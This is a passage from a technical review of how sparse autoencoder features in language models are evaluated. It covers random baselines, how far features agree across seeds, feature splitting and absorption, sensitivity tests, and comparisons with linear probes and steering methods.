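Each control helps to rule out a different explanation for good results, provided that the real SAE does clearly better than the control:

| Control | Explanation it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| The same SAE recipe on a model with shuffled weights | The features reflect the text, not what the model learned |
| Separate scores for single-token features | Easy features raise the average |
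| Frozen encoder | Any large set of random detectors would do as well |
| Frozen decoder | Random output directions would do as well |
| Soft-frozen decoder with several limits | Slight changes to random directions would be enough |
| Directions taken from the model's own weights | The task does not need an SAE |
| Artificial data with uneven frequencies and correlated features | The recipe reconstructs well but misses most features |
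| Knockoffs, with a suitable distribution | The selected features match a label by chance |

Korznikov and colleagues recommend training the frozen baselines on the same data and with the same settings as the real SAE, using several random seeds, and comparing each metric separately. One of their runs took about 12 hours on a single GPU, so three baselines with three seeds each would take about 108 GPU-hours. That is practical for an SAE of this size but not for one with millions of features, which would need a smaller version of the same recipe.

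Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) studied SAEs for image models in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. They found that the standard metrics did not correlate with one another or with an automated interpretability score that they had validated in a user study. Each metric therefore needs a separate comparison.

Ablation comparisons between a trained SAE and a random baseline should use the same tokens for both. Researchers usually measure a feature's effect on the token where it is most active, but that token often differs between SAEs. Noël trained six SAEs from the same starting weights on Gemma 2 2B, so that feature 500 in one corresponded to feature 500 in the others. A given feature was most active on the same token in any two SAEs only 13.9 per cent of the time. Measuring all six on shared tokens reduced the variance due to disagreements about individual features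 from 7.6 per cent to about zero.

A study with a small budget can choose its controls to match its claims. Shuffled weights and a frozen encoder are the most relevant controls for a claim that features are interpretable, and a frozen decoder is the most relevant for a claim that features can steer the model.

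## Repeated runs, missed cases and practical tests, from 2024

A feature can have a clear description and beat a random baseline, yet exist only because of the random weights its SAE started with. If it reflects something in the language model, another SAE trained on the same data should find it too. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reported that training was robust to a change of random seed, but later studies that compared individual features across runs found much less agreement.

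### Features that recur with another seed

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on an MLP of Pythia-160M. They used the same 8 billion tokens in the same order for both, so only the starting weights differed. They then matched the two SAEs' features one to one, choosing the matching with the highest average cosine similarity, once for the encoder rows and once for the decoder columns. A feature counted as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42 per cent of features were shared, and for SAEs with 131,072 features on Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent were.

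Adding more runs reduces the share of unmatched features only slowly. Across nine SAEs trained with different seeds, about 35 per cent of an SAE's features still had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some unmatched features were easy to interpret. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its explanation had a detection score of 0.87, but the feature it was paired with in another SAE had a similarity of just 0.10. Failing to find a concept in one SAE is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

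Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs had a decoder column with a similarity of at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of them. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the other runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5 per cent. The design of the SAE made a large difference:

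| Design | Active features per token | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| L1 | 91 | 85.6% | 76.4% | 0.6% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

The second and fourth rows have nearly the same explained variance, so L1's stability does not come only from poorer reconstruction. However, L1 needs almost three times as many active features to reach that level. Paulo and Belrose also found more overlap with L1, and Delisle and Tan's work on massive activations suggests one reason: the penalty favours one solution, while TopK allows many. Longer training helped TopK, but about 8 per cent of its features were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

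The unstable features matter less to the model. They were active on 0.18 per cent of tokens on average, compared with 0.44 per cent for stable ones. To compensate, Gerasimov and colleagues removed four unstable features for every stable one, but this still degraded the reconstruction far less than removing the stable ones. The word "substring" appeared in 39 per cent of the explanations for unstable features and 11 per cent of those for stable ones, which suggests that many unstable features respond to fragments of spelling.

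Seed stability also distinguishes a trained model from a random one, which automated interpretability scores had failed to do. When the team repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, features could still get high detection scores, but the share that was stable across seeds fell sharply. Shared training text therefore can't fully explain the agreement between seeds. Agreement still doesn't prove that the model uses a feature, since two SAEs with the same design can produce the same error.

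Gerasimov and colleagues propose that many features that fail to recur between runs are different ways of dividing up the same space, rather than noise. A pair of perpendicular axes can describe any point in a plane, and so can the same pair rotated by 30 degrees. The researchers tested this idea on artificial data in 32 dimensions, with 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to a single plane. The ordinary features recurred in nearly every run, while those in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time.

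In GPT-2, the unstable features of one run occupy much the same subspace as those of another. But this subspace has an effective dimension, by the team's measure, of more than 450, or 59 to 65 per cent of the residual stream's 768 dimensions. Agreement on such a large subspace is much weaker evidence than agreement on a plane. The researchers do not claim that the mechanism explains every unstable feature.

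Training many SAEs takes a lot of compute, so Lim, Dasari and colleagues (2026), in *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for signs in a single run that a feature would recur in others. They trained TopK SAEs with 8,192 features on Pythia-70M, using three seeds. With $k$ = 64, 64 per cent of features recurred in both other runs. With $k$ = 256, only 3 per cent did, although most features in that SAE were hardly ever active.

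The best single predictor of stability was crowding, the average similarity between a feature's decoder column and its ten nearest neighbours in the same SAE. Given one stable and one unstable feature, crowding identified the stable one 82 per cent of the time, compared with 61 per cent for activation frequency and 87 per cent for six such statistics combined. Stable features tended to be more crowded, although the team had expected them to be more isolated. Matched features were active on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while second-best matches were not, which suggests that crowded features were not just being matched to neighbours of their true counterparts. The predictor also worked on GPT-2, with 77 per cent accuracy, after Lim and colleagues rescaled the statistics for that model. Without rescaling, it did worse than chance.

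### Feature splitting and canonical units

Changing the width of an SAE also changes its features. Bricken and colleagues found a single base64 feature in an SAE with 512 features, and it split into three in one with 4,096. One of the three responds to base64 strings that encode ordinary text, which shows that feature splitting can uncover a real distinction. Base64 turns every three bytes into four characters of six bits each. In plain English text the first bit of each byte is zero, so the first of the four characters can only be one of 32 (A to Z or a to f) of the 64 possible characters. A model can use that regularity, but the narrower SAE has no separate feature for it.

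In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) argue against the hope that features eventually stop splitting and that those left are the model's basic units. They define a canonical set of units as unique, complete and atomic, where atomic means that no unit breaks down into smaller ones. They tested completeness and atomicity on GPT-2 SAEs with 768 to 98,304 features.

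To test completeness, they moved features from a wider SAE into a narrower one. Adding a feature usually lowered the reconstruction error if its decoder column had a similarity below 0.7 to every column in the narrower SAE. Otherwise the error tended to rise, because the SAE then represented the same thing twice. By this standard, 657 of the 1,536 features in their second-smallest SAE were new compared with the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure", and the smallest SAE has no similar feature.

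One test of whether SAE features can be broken into smaller ones used a meta-SAE, a second SAE trained on the decoder columns of an SAE with 49,152 features. The meta-SAE had 2,304 features and used about four of them to rebuild each column. The column for Albert Einstein broke down into features for science, famous people, Germany, astronomy, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of the meta-SAE features that made up a column, GPT-4o-mini picked the original feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, against 20 per cent for guessing.

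Sparsity can lead an SAE to combine features into one, as in the toy experiments where SAEs learned pairs of features. For example, with three colours and three shapes, a wide SAE can learn nine features such as "blue square", so that each input activates one feature instead of two.

The Einstein example is less conclusive than it looks, because the meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder columns. Part of the Einstein direction may be specific to Einstein. A model may also give related concepts similar directions without building one out of the others. The evidence for incompleteness is stronger, and Leask and colleagues conclude from it that practitioners should try several widths and choose the one that suits the task.

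### Common features that survive

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, defend the idea of basic units. They assume that each activation vector is a sum of a few atoms from a large fixed set, and prove that under certain conditions this sparse description is unique. They then ask what an SAE with too few features would learn. Number the atoms from the most to the least common, and let $p_i$ be the probability that atom $i$ is present. With the right number of active features, a sufficiently accurate SAE with $m$ features recovers every atom for which

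$$p_i \geq C \sum_{j>m} p_j,$$

where $C$ does not depend on $m$. The sum is the combined frequency of all the atoms beyond the $m$ most common. It shrinks as the SAE gets wider, so rarer atoms pass the test while the common ones stay. The guarantee is modest. If frequencies fall with the square of the rank, the number of guaranteed atoms grows with the square root of $m$, so an SAE 32 times as wide is sure to recover only about 5.7 times as many.

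The team tested the theory on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector, using SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. In the SAEs with 4,096 features, 73 per cent of the directions for one model and 69 per cent for the other had a match in every wider SAE. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59 per cent of their directions. Principal components, which are directions found by a simpler method, overlapped by at most 15 per cent and usually almost not at all.

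The theory also predicts that a broad feature lost through splitting should return in a wide enough SAE, and Peng and colleagues found examples. In an SAE with 512 features, one feature responded to almost all the tested words beginning with "a". With 2,048, the closest equivalent missed most words beginning with "ab", "ap" or "as", which narrower features covered. With 131,072, a general "a" feature returned and caught at least 93 per cent of each group, alongside features for the individual prefixes. This dip in coverage disappeared when they gave the narrower SAEs as many active features as the widest ones. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active features, as Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had argued about mixed features in general.

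Much of the conflict with the earlier studies arises because they measure different things. About 2,900 features of a 4,096-feature SAE survive at every larger size, but they make up only 2 per cent of the features in the widest SAE. The other 98 per cent could all change with the seed without contradicting Peng and colleagues. Their result is also compatible with Leask and colleagues' finding that wider SAEs contain new features, because it concerns what happens to the features already in the smaller SAE.

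Frequency explains some of the rest. In the embedding models, common features were more likely to recur, and the stable features in GPT-2 were more than twice as frequent as the unstable ones. But Lim and colleagues found that frequency alone was a weak predictor, and Paulo and Belrose found many frequently active features that appeared in only one run.

The effect of the type of model is still unknown. Peng and colleagues have not tested the residual stream but list doing so as a next step. GPT-2's residual stream has many stable features, so stability is not limited to embeddings, but nobody has shown that broad features return there as SAEs get wider.

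The two sides still disagree about whether the features are atomic. Peng and colleagues would call the Einstein feature a molecule, which should split into simpler features in a larger SAE with enough active features. Yet they use the features of their own largest SAE as stand-ins for atoms, and an even larger one might split those too. Their remedy of allowing more active features reduced splitting in the embedding models, but in TopK SAEs for language models it made features less likely to recur with another seed.

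### Absorption

A feature that recurs in every run may still be inactive on text that fits its description. One cause is absorption, as when a Labrador feature activates on text about Labradors but the dog feature does not. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied absorption using the first letter of a word, a property that is easy to check.

In one SAE for Gemma 2 2B, feature 6510 seems to respond to words that start with S. It is active on most of them but not on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", is active on that word instead. Feature 1085's decoder column has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the direction for "starts with S", about a fifth of feature 6510's similarity. But its activation on "short" is about five times as strong as feature 6510's usual activation on other S words, so it contributes a similar amount along that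 direction.

The researchers then checked whether the model uses this contribution. They asked it for the first letter of "short" and ablated each feature in turn. Ablating feature 1085 had by far the largest effect on the answer, but it had little effect once they had removed the "starts with S" component from the feature's direction. The model was therefore getting the first letter from a feature that anyone reading its top examples would label "short".

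The L1 penalty favours this arrangement for the same reason that it favours merging two concepts that often occur together. Suppose the perpendicular unit vectors $s$ and $t$ represent "starts with S" and "short", and both are present at strength 1 in the word "short". If the second feature has the direction $(s+t)/\sqrt{2}$, it can reconstruct the word by itself, which lowers the L1 penalty from 2 to 1.41. The first feature must then stay inactive on "short". Its encoder row can be $s - t$, which gives 1 on other words that start with S and 1 − 1 = 0 on "short". The reconstruction is perfect in every case.

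A third feature is unnecessary here because "short" never occurs without its first letter. The same arrangement also lowers a penalty on the number of active features and frees a place for another feature in a TopK SAE, so it doesn't depend on L1. In a toy model with four features, an L1 SAE recovered all of them when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared once one could occur only together with another.

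To measure absorption, Chanin and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier on the raw activation vectors, to recognise each first letter. They looked for words that the probe classified correctly but on which all the SAE's main features for that letter were inactive. They counted such a word as absorbed if one other feature had a clearly larger effect on the spelling task than the rest and pointed partly along the probe's direction. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including L1 and TopK SAEs, and it was more common in wide SAEs and in those with few active features. The method probably undercounts absorption because it misses cases where the main feature is only weakened or where several features share the absorbed part.

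Increasing the number of active features per token (L0) reduces absorption but lowers specificity. In the Gemma SAEs, first-letter features had high specificity and low sensitivity when L0 was low, and the reverse when it was high. Matryoshka SAEs instead address absorption by changing the loss. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) extends the first-letter test to families of concepts and also counts partial absorption.

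Absorption does not explain why features change with the seed. Paulo and Belrose point out that raising $k$ reduces absorption but also reduces the overlap between seeds.

### Sensitivity on new text

First letters are convenient to test because every word has a known answer, but most features have no list of correct answers. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, used a language model to write the test cases instead. For each feature, they collected 15 excerpts of about 21 tokens that activate it, including the ten that activate it most strongly. GPT-4.1-mini read these and wrote ten new texts of the same kind. The feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it.

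The procedure leaves out written descriptions because, with one, a failure could mean either that the feature is unreliable or that the description is too broad. In early trials, adding automatic descriptions to the prompt produced texts that activated the features less often.

On a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million features, most of the features tested did well. But of 1,347 features with an automated interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 were active on no more than half of the new texts, and 23 on no more than a fifth. A feature can therefore have coherent examples and a high score but miss at least half of the relevant text, though only about 6 per cent of the high-scoring features did.

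Blinded human raters checked whether the new texts were fair. They rated 79 per cent of the texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83 per cent of genuine activating excerpts. The sample was small, with 62 failures and 24 genuine excerpts, and at least one rater was an author.

Average sensitivity fell as SAEs got wider, from 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features to 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. The decline appeared in all seven SAE designs that Tian and colleagues compared, including Matryoshka. At a fixed width, SAEs with more active features had higher average sensitivity, which fits what Chanin and colleagues found about absorption.

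These averages probably make the SAEs look better than they are. The team tested only features with at least 15 activating examples in 2 million tokens, and dropped those that often became inactive when it shortened the excerpts. In the SAEs with a million features, these filters removed 79 per cent of the features. Rare features and those that depend on long contexts are therefore largely missing from the results.

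### The number of active features

A year later, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, reached what looks like the opposite conclusion about L0. They trained TopK SAEs on GPT-2 with three widths and three values of $k$, and asked how often a feature that is active on a text stays active on a paraphrase. For what they call rare features, the answer depended on $k$ and hardly at all on width:

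| Setting | Average sensitivity of rare features |
|---|---|
| k = 32 | 0.645 |
| k = 64 | 0.591 |
| k = 128 | 0.497 |
| 3,072 features | 0.575 |
| 6,144 features | 0.589 |
| 12,288 features | 0.570 |

Reconstruction error fell as $k$ rose, so choosing $k$ by that measure would have made these features less reliable. Huang and colleagues trace the drop in reliability to the cutoff between the features that make the top $k$ and those that just miss it. The scores on either side of the cutoff differed by less than 0.01 on 10 per cent of inputs with $k$ = 32, and on 54 per cent with $k$ = 128. When the scores are that close, a small change in wording can push a feature out of the top $k$. One feature ranked 128th on the original sentence and 155th on a paraphrase with the same content. Active features closest to the cutoff dropped out 94 per cent of the time, compared with 0.6 per cent for those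 furthest from it.

Their repair adds a term to the training loss. For each feature $i$ that is active on a text, it looks at the feature's score $a_i(x')$ on a paraphrase $x'$:

$$L_{\text{rank}} = \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_i\Big[\max\big(0,\; \gamma - (a_i(x') - B(x'))\big)\Big].$$

Here $B(x')$ is a smoothed average of the eight scores just below the cutoff. The term is positive unless the feature's score exceeds this average by at least the margin $\gamma$. On held-out text, it raised the sensitivity of rare features in GPT-2 from 0.467 to 0.555 and left the reconstruction error almost unchanged. The gain was 1.7 percentage points on Qwen2.5-1.5B, and there was none on Gemma 2 9B.

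The two sensitivity studies measure different things. Tian and colleagues model their new texts mostly on a feature's strongest examples, where its activation is usually far above any cutoff. Huang and colleagues count every activation, including the weak ones that a larger $k$ allows. A paraphrase can also remove what a feature responds to. A feature for the word "short" should become inactive when "brief" replaces it, but the paraphrase test counts that as a failure.

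Two details of the TopK study limit what it shows about ordinary use. It tests features on the average of all the token vectors in a text, although the SAE was trained to reconstruct the vectors of single tokens. It also classes features as rare if they are active on 0.5 to 5 per cent of vectors, which is not rare for an SAE. With 12,288 features and $k$ = 128, the average feature is active on about 1 per cent of vectors. The features in this group can also change with $k$. The safest conclusion from both studies is that a higher L0 makes strong activations more reliable but adds weak, unreliable ones.

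### Comparisons with simple methods

Someone who wants to detect harmful prompts may not care whether a feature is atomic, as long as it works better than the alternatives. In 2025 three groups compared SAEs with alternatives and found that SAEs performed worse.

Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested probing on 113 datasets by training classifiers on SAE features and comparing them with standard ones, such as logistic regression on the raw activation vectors. They chose four difficult settings: little data, very unequal class sizes, wrong labels, and test data that differ from the training data. A small set of meaningful features should help most in these settings because it leaves a classifier fewer ways to go wrong. Averaged over the datasets, the SAE classifiers did worse than logistic regression in all four settings.

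An SAE could still be useful if it outperformed standard methods on some datasets and a researcher could tell in advance which ones. The team combined SAE-based classifiers with standard ones and found no consistent gain over combinations of standard methods alone. SAEs also initially looked promising for finding spurious correlations and badly labelled data, but simple methods did about as well.

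Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind trained detectors for harmful intent and tested them on kinds of prompt absent from the training data. Linear probes on the raw activations were almost perfect. Probes restricted to about 20 SAE features fitted the training data but did clearly worse on the new prompts, and training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half the gap. As a result, the team lowered the priority of basic SAE research, though the company still released Gemma Scope 2 later that year.

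The main comparison for steering is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which used Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. A language model rated each steered answer on whether it contained the target concept, followed the instruction and read fluently, and the benchmark combined the three ratings into a score from 0 to 2. Asking for the concept in the prompt averaged about 0.9. Adding the difference between average activations with and without the concept scored about 0.24, and steering with SAE features scored about 0.17. For detecting concepts, the same difference reached an AUROC of about 0.94 and SAE features reached about 0.70, where 0.5 is chance.

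*AxBench* chose each SAE feature by its automatic label, so a mislabelled feature lowers the SAE's score. Ronge and colleagues describe a "coffee" feature that responds to "coffin", which shows how easily a label can be wrong. The competing directions were derived from labelled examples of the concept, which SAE training does not use. These are fair objections to using the scores to measure what SAEs contain. They matter less in practice, because someone who already knows which concept they want can usually write a prompt or collect a few examples.

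### Looking for what nobody has named

The most persuasive reply is that these tests all start from a known concept. Peng and colleagues made this argument in their 2025 paper *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A linear probe needs labels, so it cannot find a category that no one has thought to label.

Their 2026 work on atomic features shows some of what such a search can produce. They extracted 114,762 pairs of broader and narrower features from one SAE using only activations, including a chain from food to potatoes to hash browns. They also compared the SAEs with k-means, a standard way to sort data into clusters. Adding clusters in k-means makes all of them narrower, while wider SAEs kept about as many broad features and added narrow ones. About 11,000 features of the widest SAE for one embedding model had a close match in the SAE for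 the other, so some of these categories do not depend on a single model.

SAEs used for discovery should also be compared with baselines. In an Anthropic exercise where teams searched for a model's hidden objective, plain semantic search was a strong alternative to an SAE. A list of 100,000 features will always contain some surprising ones, so a fair test would measure whether people find more true and useful things with an SAE than with search or clustering in the same time.

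In the 2026 baseline experiments by Korznikov and colleagues, partly frozen SAEs came close to trained ones in probing and editing tests, so the results have not improved the case for current SAEs on known concepts. *takeaways from our recent work on sae probing*, a post about the 2025 probing study, accepts that a better design might change this, but warns against treating that hope as evidence for current SAEs.
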